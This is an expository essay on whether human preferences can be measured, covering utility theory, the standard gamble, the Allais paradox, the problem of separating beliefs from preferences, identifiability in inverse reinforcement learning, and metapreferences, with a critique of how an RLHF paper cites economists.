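# Whether human preferences can be measured

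## What it means to measure a preference

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and often to judge whether a change leaves them better or worse off. Philosophers base theories of rational choice and some theories of wellbeing on preferences. All of this work depends on finding out what a person's preferences are, and much of it attaches numbers to the result. People have long disputed whether this is possible, and the dispute involves several distinct doubts.

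In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that training language models on people's comparisons between answers assumes that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. They report two groups of economists who dispute these assumptions. A minority hold that preferences, if they exist, are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. Some behavioural economists deny that preferences exist. They regard "preference" as a methodological tool for indirectly capturing psychological predispositions, perceived norms and duties, commitments to social order, or legal constraints. Lambert's later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeats the passage almost word for word.

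Each position has one citation. Hirschman's *Against Parsimony* (1984) is cited for the claim that preferences are difficult to measure. Its basic thesis is that economists give too simple-minded an account even of consumption and production. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), an article about legal order, is cited for the claim that preferences do not exist. Neither work appears to be about measurement, and whether either supports the doubt that preferences can be measured remains to be examined.

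### Rankings and numbers

The standard theory starts from a ranking. Write A ≽ B for "this person considers A at least as good as B". She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions on such a ranking:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
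- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness requires a person to have a view on every pair of options, and people often lack one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Some of these gaps close once the person thinks harder or learns more. Others could close in several ways, and some may never close. How much this matters depends on how preference is defined. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, completeness is automatic, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If it is a judgement that one thing is better than another, a questionnaire with no "don't know" option will produce a complete ranking even from a person who does not have one.

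Transitivity is more plausibly part of the meaning of "prefer". The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length meant, and that the same was true of "preferred to". Another argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of what she has already lost. Even if it works, it shows only that cyclic preferences are unwise, not that people lack them.

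A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the numbers reproduce a preference ranking, and a representation theorem is a proof that preferences which meet stated conditions have such a function. The simplest representation theorem says that a ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. When a ranking meets both conditions, each option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is at least as high as B's. If B is not also at least as good as A, then A's score counts A itself and B's does not, so A's score is higher. Conversely, the stamp collector's cyclic preferences have no utility function, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible for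 any three numbers.

Some milder failures of transitivity still allow a numerical description of preferences. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. She cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No ordinary utility function fits her preferences, but a function with a threshold does. Each cup's score is minus its number of grains, and she prefers one cup to another only when its score is higher by more than, for instance, 50. This description is looser than the one the first theorem provides.

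A representation theorem usually has a second part, about uniqueness, which determines what the numbers mean. In the finite case, any other assignment of numbers in the same order works equally well. If 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking of three options, so do 1,000, 2 and −7. Such a scale is called ordinal, because only the order of the numbers carries information. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore meaningless. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so a 50–50 gamble between the first pair looks better. But replacing 5 with 10 keeps the order the same and makes the averages 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better, although no preference has changed.

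### How much more one option is worth

Measuring the strength of a preference ("how much more do you like the sea than the mountains?") requires an interval scale, on which differences can be meaningfully compared. Temperature in degrees Celsius is a familiar example, where the step from 27 to 29 degrees is the same size as the step from 41 to 43. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to obtain such a scale for preferences. This procedure is usually called the standard gamble.

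Let A be a week by the sea, B a week in the mountains and C a week at home, and suppose a person ranks them in that order. An experimenter offers her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. With p at 50% she takes the mountains. With p at 70% she takes the lottery, and at 60% she is indifferent. Now fix the ends of the scale by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If she values a lottery at the average of its prizes, each weighted by its probability, then

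u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With u(A) = 5 and u(C) = 1 instead, the same answer gives u(B) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and every new utility is four times the old one plus one. The person is still indifferent at 60%, and the step from home to the mountains is still one and a half times the step from the mountains to the sea (0.6 against 0.4 on the old scale, 2.4 against 1.6 on the new). But the ratios between the utilities themselves change, with the sea having about 1.67 times the utility of the mountains on the old scale and 1.47 times on the new. It is therefore meaningless to say that she likes the sea "two thirds more" than the mountains.

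This calculation took for granted that she weighs lotteries by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on her preferences. Her ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy two more conditions:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
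- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a lottery that yields A with probability p and some third thing otherwise is at least as good as a lottery that yields B with probability p and the same third thing otherwise.

Without continuity, the standard gamble might have no answer. Some people object to continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, though they would presumably cross a street, which carries such a chance, to pick up a $10 bill. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. Any two such functions differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so utility is measured on an interval scale.

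*Basic Measurement Theory* holds that whether a scale is an interval scale is as unambiguous as any other question in mathematics and does not depend on the experimenter's whims. That is true of the theorem, but whether actual people meet its conditions is a separate question. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people do not. In the version below, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

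| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is safe. They also prefer L3 to L4 because the risk of getting nothing is large either way and the bigger prize seems worth one more losing ticket. If we substitute utilities and cancel the last column, which is the same within each pair, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, so people with this pattern have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for an experimenter to find, however clear their preferences may be to them. The standard gamble has the same problem because it also compares a certainty with a risk. A person who gives certainty special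 weight will require a higher chance of the seaside before she gives up the mountains, so the resulting number will reflect that weight as well as her liking for mountains.

Even when all the conditions hold, the numbers represent preferences, not amounts of pleasure. Economists before the twentieth century largely thought of utility as pleasure and assumed that a person prefers whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could accurately measure pleasure, social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of more and less. As a result, economists gave up on measuring pleasure, took preference as the basic notion, and constructed later utility functions from it.

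The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent at 60%, and so both have u(B) = 0.6, but one may find home miserable and the seaside blissful, while the other finds home dull and the seaside fairly pleasant. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare, which the gambles do not provide.

### Choices and answers

Data on preferences come from what people do or what they say. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. On the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory altogether. Most economists did not follow him, but the technique of deriving rankings from choices and testing whether the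 choices are consistent has survived. The best-known test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who chooses X when Y is available never choose Y and turn down X from another set containing both.

A stated preference is one that an observer infers from what a person says when asked. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. Everyone who holds a lottery ticket, for example, has a preference about which ticket wins. Johnston et al., in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, point out that stated-preference methods are the only available way to estimate "non-use" values, such as the value a person places on a remote wetland she will never visit. They also call the methods controversial and say that well-publicised cases have magnified disputes over their validity.

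An answer to a question can count as evidence either as behaviour, like a purchase, or as a report from the only person with direct access to the mind in question. The difference matters when answers and purchases disagree. On the first view, the person has made different choices in different circumstances, while on the second, a sincere answer might show that the purchase was a mistake. An experimenter can run the standard gamble with real or imagined holidays and use the same arithmetic, but a result of 0.6 may be evidence of different things in the two cases.

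### Four separate doubts

"Preferences cannot be measured" may mean any of four things.

The existence claim is that there is no preference to measure. A customer pressed to say which of two nearly identical white paints she prefers may have no preference and name one at random. Some sceptics extend this claim from unusual cases to preferences in general.

The identification claim is that a person has a preference, but we cannot tell from the data what it is. For example, a man takes the bus to work although the train is faster. He may like the bus better, or he may think the trains are always late, and his daily choice is consistent with both explanations.

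According to the stability claim, measuring a preference changes it. For example, a listener asked to rank ten songs might play each one attentively for the first time and come to love one she used to skip. Her ranking would then reflect a real preference, but not the one she had before she was asked.

The content claim is that the procedure measures something other than preference. For example, if a waiter asks a diner how his meal was, and the diner says "lovely" out of politeness even though his soup was cold, the waiter has measured the diner's manners rather than how much he liked the meal.

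None of these claims entails another. The diner knows what he thought of the soup, his opinion does not shift when the waiter asks, and he would give it on an anonymous card, so only the content claim is true of him. The bus passenger may have had one settled preference for years, which shapes his choice along with his beliefs about trains. The song-lover has a definite ranking at each moment and reports it honestly. Even the existence claim does not entail the others. A houseplant turns to the light every time, so its behaviour is stable and fits only one ranking of light and shade, but those who think of preferences as states of mind will still say that it has none. And the paint customer's random answer may measure nothing, rather than something other than a preference.

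The summary by Lambert and colleagues touches on all four claims. It states the existence claim explicitly, and its list of things that "preference" might really stand for (norms, duties, legal constraints) is a version of the content claim. Elsewhere in the paper they make the stability claim, saying that human preferences drift constantly and that judging many examples in a row may shift them. The remark that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure is vaguer, but is most naturally read as the identification claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the denial that preferences exist. If preferences are hard to measure because people have preferences about their preferences, then preferences do exist, in greater number than economists usually count, and a sceptic cannot hold both views.

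A good procedure for measuring preferences should at least give consistent results. The traveller who was indifferent at 60% this week should be indifferent somewhere near 60% next week, if nothing relevant has happened to her.

A measurement of preference should also predict choices that were not used to make it. Suppose a second gamble between the sea and home gives a week in the city, D, a utility of 0.3. Since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the theory predicts that she will be indifferent between D and a lottery she has not yet seen, an even chance of the mountains or home. If she instead needs a 70% chance of the mountains to be indifferent, then 0.6 and 0.3 are not utilities on a common interval scale, even if she always gives the same answers to the questions that produced them.

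Finally, the procedure should measure what it is meant to measure, which is harder to check. The diner would say "lovely" again if the waiter asked again, and anyone who knows him could predict that he will say it at the next restaurant. Showing that his answers were never about the soup takes other evidence, such as whether he ever books a table at the first restaurant again. How much this last requirement matters depends on the purpose. A shopkeeper deciding how much tea to order needs only accurate predictions of what people will buy, but someone who wants to say that a policy gives people what they prefer also needs evidence that the procedure measures their preferences.

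## What choices leave undetermined: preference, belief and error

The example of the bus passenger who may like buses or may distrust trains illustrates a general argument. A person's choice depends on what she prefers, what she believes about her options, and how she gets from these to a decision, which may involve mistakes. Many combinations of preference, belief and error would produce the same choices, so an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell which preference is hers.

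*Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala, 2019) describes two men choosing between pizzerias. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and goes there too. If Vesuvio is open, the simplest rule of revealed preference ranks Bella Napoli first for both men, which is wrong about Tony.

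Tony and Vincent both give nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would be sorry to lose the fair, but he expects that nobody else will pay. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and would not pay even if everyone else did. An observer cannot tell their preferences apart by checking which options were really open. The observer has to know what Tony expects of his neighbours, which depends in turn on what he thinks they want and expect.

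Inferring people's preferences from their choices requires knowing their beliefs, but inferring those beliefs from choices requires knowing the preferences. Tony's trip to Bella Napoli is evidence that he thinks Vesuvio is closed, but only if we already know that he likes Vesuvio better. Guala calls this a methodological circle. He thinks that breaking it with separate information about beliefs is perfectly good science, though it means no longer defining preference by choice alone. Samuelson's original theory avoided the problem because it dealt with consumers who know exactly what they are buying.

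### Bets on the weather

When people bet on uncertain events, the circle takes a mathematical form. Suppose a woman can choose among bets that pay her x pounds if it rains tomorrow and y pounds if it stays dry. She thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, and a pound is worth the same to her in either weather. She then values a bet at

1/2 × x + 1/2 × y.

Now suppose instead that she thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but a pound is worth only half as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she stays indoors and has nothing to spend it on. The value of the bet is then

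2/3 × 1/2 × x + 1/3 × 1 × y = 1/3 × x + 1/3 × y.

This is two thirds of the earlier value for every possible bet, so both descriptions rank all bets in the same order. Her bets will not show which description is true, however many she accepts or refuses, because her choices depend only on the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by the value of money in that weather.

Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which a person receives it. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general result. Let μ(s) be the person's probability for state s, and let u_s be her utility for money in that state. If we replace μ(s) with any other probabilities μ̃(s) that give every state some chance, and replace each u_s with u_s × μ(s)/μ̃(s), the new probabilities and utilities fit her choices exactly as well.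 An observer could therefore attribute to the woman any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, as long as he adjusts the value of a pound in wet weather to match. The standard gamble avoids this problem because the experimenter announces the probabilities, which nobody can do for her private probability of rain.

The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same whatever happens, after which only one set of probabilities fits a person's choices. That assumption may be harmless for weather, but Tsakas gives an example where it matters. A man is completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, so she would gain $90,000 if he does and lose $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think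 he has a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.1 × 90,000 = 0.9 × 10,000. But if a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he is well, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance is 50%.

The example adapts one that Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, whose theorem is the standard account of how bets reveal probabilities. Savage replied that the problem was serious but he would live with it until something better turned up.

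State-dependence sometimes leaves traces in choices, though it leaves none in those of the woman betting on the weather. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If she lives, he will value x dollars at x. If she dies, he will become more cautious and value them at √x. He can bet either on her death or on an event that can happen only if she survives and that he thinks has a 10% chance. For a prize of $100 he bets on the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9 he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His bets seem to imply that each event is more likely than the other, so an observer can tell that something is wrong with the assumption that money has the same value to him whether or not she survives.

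A theory with both beliefs and preferences therefore cannot fit every set of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a condition, due to Echenique and Saito, that a set of choices under uncertainty meets exactly when a single probability distribution and a single utility function of a standard shape account for all of them. Some sets of choices fail this test, but any set that passes also fits every rescaled pair of probabilities and state-dependent utilities.

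Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. As Tsakas points out, every pair that fits the wife's insurance choices gives the same predictions about her further insurance choices. But the pairs give different predictions when the observer applies her supposed belief to other decisions, such as whether to book a holiday for next summer.

### Goals and mistakes

The people in these examples may have false beliefs, but they act sensibly on them. Real people also forget things, misjudge odds and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is cannot use that person's behaviour to rule out anything she might want.

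The setting is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy π lists what she does in every situation. A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her good sense and biases. The observer knows π perfectly, which no real observer could, and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

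Any reward function R can be part of a solution, because it fits perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial.

A more troubling solution reverses the person's goals. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a student revises every evening and passes her exams. She may want to pass and be good at planning, or she may want to fail and plan so badly that she always does what a sensible person who wanted to pass would do. Both explanations fit her behaviour. Asking her doesn't settle which is right, because speech is also behaviour, and if she wants to fail, her bad planning will also lead her to say she hopes to pass. Watching her in new situations doesn't help either, because if she wants to fail,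 she will still act like someone who wants to pass.

The story about wanting to fail is absurd, but its complexity gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning one of the student's stories into the other takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are of similar length.

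Other strange explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The student might want nothing and carry out π mechanically. She might do exactly what she wants at each moment, and so never make a mistake. Or she might always do what she least wants, and so never be right. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of π. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to produce π.

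The argument depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could express the true explanation in one character and make all the others very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. Even then, explanations of similar length can differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But which of the student's two stories is shorter depends on the language, and nothing about the student determines which language to use.

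They also argue that a realistic explanation, in which people are partly sensible and partly biased, is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, but the reversal of goals does not depend on it.

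People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Behaviour and simplicity are not enough to produce that agreement, so people must also share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They do not conclude that nobody can know what anyone else wants.

### What stays open when people choose well

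If the observer assumes that a person pursues her goals competently, most of the strange explanations disappear, and mathematicians can say precisely what ambiguity remains. Suppose a commuter comes to a fork every morning, where the left path goes through a park and the right one along the high street, and she usually turns left. One explanation is that the park gives her 3 units of reward, the high street gives her 2, and the turns themselves give her none. Another is that she gets 5 units from turning left and −2 from the park, with the right-hand route unchanged. Both explanations give a total of 3 for going left and 2 for going right, so they predict the same choices, even though she enjoys the park in the first and dislikes it in the second.

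The turning account adds 5 units to the step that brings her to the park and subtracts 5 from whatever she does there. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shifts of this kind are essentially the only ambiguity left in a standard model of choice over time. Their proof assumes we already know how the person's actions affect what happens next and how much she discounts the future.

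New circumstances can remove even this ambiguity. Suppose the commuter knows that builders have diverted the left path to the high street. On the park account, both turns are now worth 2, so she should be indifferent, but on the turning account, going left is worth 7, so she should still turn left. Cao and colleagues showed more generally that evidence from several environments narrows the range of possible reward functions, as reported in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

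Some ambiguity can remain, depending on how the result will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The paper compares kinds of data by the ambiguities they leave, and uses of the result by the ambiguities that don't affect them. The difference between the two accounts doesn't matter for predicting the commuter's route on an ordinary morning, but it does matter to a council that wants to know whether she would miss the park.

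The assumption of competence usually allows for some random error. In the most common version, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she chooses A 73% of the time, then β × (r_A − r_B) is about 1. The difference in reward may be 1 with β at 1, or 2 with β at 1/2. When β is the same for all her choices, this is only a matter of units. When it varies, a 73% split may mean that she narrowly prefers A and chose with care, or that she strongly prefers A and was distracted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the training of AI systems on people's comparisons, proposes a lower β wherever bias is likely, so that those answers count for less. Somebody still has to judge where bias is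 likely.

Occasional errors help the observer because they show how close the options are in value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning which actions serve her best. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can in general discover her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others. He can learn the rest only if how often she chooses a worse action depends on how much worse it is, as it does under Boltzmann rationality.

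Any such model of how people decide will be partly wrong. For example, most work assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much psychological evidence suggests that they discount the near future more steeply. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of decision-making led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate ambiguity or false modelling assumptions entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

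Inferred preferences can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The paper also describes how Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had hardly tried. The route model's success is evidence that it predicts well, but weaker evidence that its 360 million parameters describe what travellers care about, since other parameters might have predicted the same trips.

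### Other evidence about beliefs

Economists can also ask people what they believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that observed choices fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so economists should measure expectations directly, as probabilities, instead of assuming them. Surveys have increasingly done this since the early 1990s. According to Koşar and O'Dea's review of the use of such data, economists had previously almost always estimated their models of decision-making from choices alone. Tsakas discusses a study that used women's contraceptive choices and the probabilities they gave of becoming pregnant to estimate how much they wanted or feared a pregnancy.

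This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, and paying people for accuracy does not guarantee that. The most popular scheme pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that the paralysed man's wife would misreport even under this scheme. If she believes he has a 1/2 chance of recovering, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, her best report is 2/3, because it moves some of the payment to the outcome in which she values it more.

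His own solution is to ask about something else. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. An experimenter offers the wife bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers. Since he is well whenever such a bet pays, the value of a dollar is the same on both sides of it and cancels out. Say these bets show that if he recovers, she would think it 80% likely that he had the drug, and similar bets show that if he does not, she would think it 40% likely. Let q be her overall probability that he recovers. Then

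0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5,

so q = 0.25. Recovery on the placebo has a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the placebo itself has a probability of 0.5. She therefore thinks that he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

The calculation assumes that she does not care about the drug apart from its effect on his health, that a placebo would leave her opinion of his chances unchanged, and that she accepts the 50% figure. Her choices cannot confirm these assumptions, but they are much easier to believe than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband can move. Baccelli argues instead that a complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. An experimenter might ask the wife how she would bet if the chance of recovery were exactly 50%. Her answer would show how much she values money in each case, and her real bets would then reveal what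 she believes about his chances. But she can only imagine that choice, so the experimenter has to trust what she says.

An observer can also change what people learn and see how they respond. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 75% of the time and another 50% of the time, but the diner fails to notice one good meal in five. This biased diner will choose exactly like an attentive one whose restaurants serve good meals 60% and 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where such diners eat can do no better than guess which of them is biased.

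Confirmation bias is easier to expose. If the observer can arrange a run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant, an unbiased diner will give up on it, while one who dismisses evidence against his opinion will keep going back. With a precise model of the bias, and if the diner starts out confident enough, the observer can calculate how many bad meals would suffice to distinguish the two. The same test can't distinguish the diner who overlooks good meals from an attentive one, because both notice every bad meal.

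Richer choices can also help separate preferences from beliefs. In *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, Salonia (2025) considers people whose beliefs directly affect how they feel, such as patients who avoid a test because they would rather not know the result. He shows that an observer can recover their preferences, their beliefs and how they revise those beliefs from their choices about which options to have later, depending on what happens. This result too rests on assumptions about how people decide.

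### Whether preferences are a special case

Many measurements have to separate two unknowns in this way. How bright a star looks depends on how much light it gives off and how far away it is. A star that is twice as far away as another but four times as luminous looks equally bright. For nearby stars, astronomers find the distance separately, from the star's apparent shift as the Earth orbits the Sun, and then calculate the luminosity. Tsakas compares his method to instrumental variables, a standard statistical technique that replaces a doubtful assumption about one quantity with a more plausible assumption about another. Separating preferences from beliefs therefore seems to be an ordinary measurement problem.

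The astronomer's assumption about the Earth's orbit is factual, and she can check it by other means. But to separate preferences from mistakes, an observer has to decide what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts. For example, people who choose the sure $2,400 in Allais's first pair of lotteries and the riskier lottery in his second may value certainty for its own sake, or they may care only about their average winnings and exaggerate a 1% risk of getting nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational here, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

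We can predict the next such choice without knowing which explanation is right, since both lead us to expect the sure $2,400 again. But a financial adviser choosing for a client needs to know, because he should take the sure $2,400 if she values certainty for its own sake, and the gamble, which is worth $2,409 on average, if she cares only about average winnings.

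## Preferences about one's own preferences

Suppose the adviser learns that his client values certainty for its own sake, but that she considers this timidity and would like to get over it. Her preference for certainty and her preference to be rid of it point to different investments.

Her wish to be bolder is a metapreference, a preference about which preferences to have. Philosophers also call it a second-order preference, and their usual example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining every evening, and smokes, but would rather be a man who preferred abstaining. Richard Jeffrey used a smoker like this in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). Ji (2025) calls Jeffrey's example the first formal illustration of the idea in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*. The smoker does not contradict himself, because his first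 preference compares two ways of spending the evening and his second compares two characters he might have.

Lambert and colleagues report that a minority of economists think people's preferences about their own preferences make measurement prohibitively hard. That could be because these higher-order preferences obscure the ordinary ones, or because nobody can find out what the higher-order preferences are.

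### What the smoker wants

A metapreference is easy to confuse with an ordinary conflict of desires. A man who wants to smoke a cigarette and also wants to run a marathon has conflicting desires, but both are about what he does and what happens to him. If one pill made cigarettes harmless and another removed the desire to smoke, the first would be enough for him if his only other concern were his lungs. Jeffrey's smoker would still want the second, because he dislikes having the craving. Most real smokers who want to quit probably care about both their health and the craving, so their metapreference is hard to isolate.

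A metapreference also does not have to be a moral belief. Ji recounts the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Bruce, a young man who agrees to take part in a crime but loses his nerve and leaves before it starts. Leaving is consistent with Bruce's morals, but he may see it as a failure to control his fear and wish he were tougher. Conversely, someone can believe that eating meat is wrong and still be glad to enjoy the taste.

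Expecting to regret a choice is also different from wanting different preferences. A woman who orders a third glass of wine may expect to be sorry in the morning, and she may turn out to be wrong. She can make that prediction without wishing she liked wine less.

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the distinctions that most later writers use. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is narrower, because it is a desire that a certain desire be the one that moves you to act. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting the craving to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition for it.

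According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary for a university course, Frankfurt held that every person has second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to prevail. He called a creature without them a wanton. A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires prevails. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to prevail. If it never does, he takes the drug as often as an addicted wanton would, so an observer who sees only their drug-taking cannot tell which of them has a second-order volition.

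In standard economic theory, each person has one preference ordering. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Amartya Sen objects that economists use this ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

An alternative is to rank preference orderings themselves, an idea that goes back to Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). Suppose a woman can spend her evenings running, reading or watching television, and likes television best and running least. She might most want to have the reverse ordering, but also think it would be some improvement just to prefer reading to television. A ranking of orderings can record that smaller improvement, which a simple wish to be different, such as a smoker's, leaves out. *Revealed Meta-Preferences*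 (Silva-Leander, 2024) reworks the axioms of revealed preference to fit Sen's critique, in order to connect choices with underlying preferences even when people do not consistently maximise utility.

### What Hirschman argued

Metapreferences are the first of three complications that Hirschman wanted to add to economics in *Against Parsimony*. People can ask whether they want to have the preferences they have. The answer sometimes changes what they do, and Hirschman thought that economists who hoped to understand economic change should take an interest in metapreferences. Bianchi (2015) gives a detailed account of his argument in *Disappointment and Public action*.

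Hirschman distinguished two ways in which choices change. Someone may drift from apples to pears without thinking about it, perhaps because of an advertisement. Following Frankfurt, he called such changes wanton. But someone who gives up meat after months of arguing with herself has changed her values. For Hirschman, a taste is almost by definition something that people don't argue about, and once they do, it has become a value. He also held that price changes alone are not enough to change people's values.

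Hirschman said that a metapreference has no independent existence if it always agrees with what a person chooses, and that we may doubt it exists if it always conflicts with what she chooses. He compared constant conflict to a "tie-in purchase", in which the consumer buys guilt and regret along with the thing she prefers. An observer can therefore detect a metapreference when a person has been choosing against it and then starts choosing differently.

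People can have metapreferences without meeting this condition, but we couldn't detect them. An unwilling addict who never manages to stop is permanently in conflict. His failure doesn't show that he has no wish to stop, just as a prisoner who never leaves his cell may still want to. At the other extreme, a woman may have exactly the tastes she would choose to have. Her metapreference has nothing to change for now, but she might fight hard if a new taste threatened to replace one of them.

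Hirschman was telling economists where to look for something they had missed, and nothing in his argument implies that ordinary preferences cannot be measured. According to Ji, Hirschman did discuss practical difficulties in observing second-order preferences through individual choices. This is probably the closest he comes to the view Lambert and colleagues cite him for, but it concerns only second-order preferences. It gives no reason to think that we can't find out whether the smoker prefers smoking.

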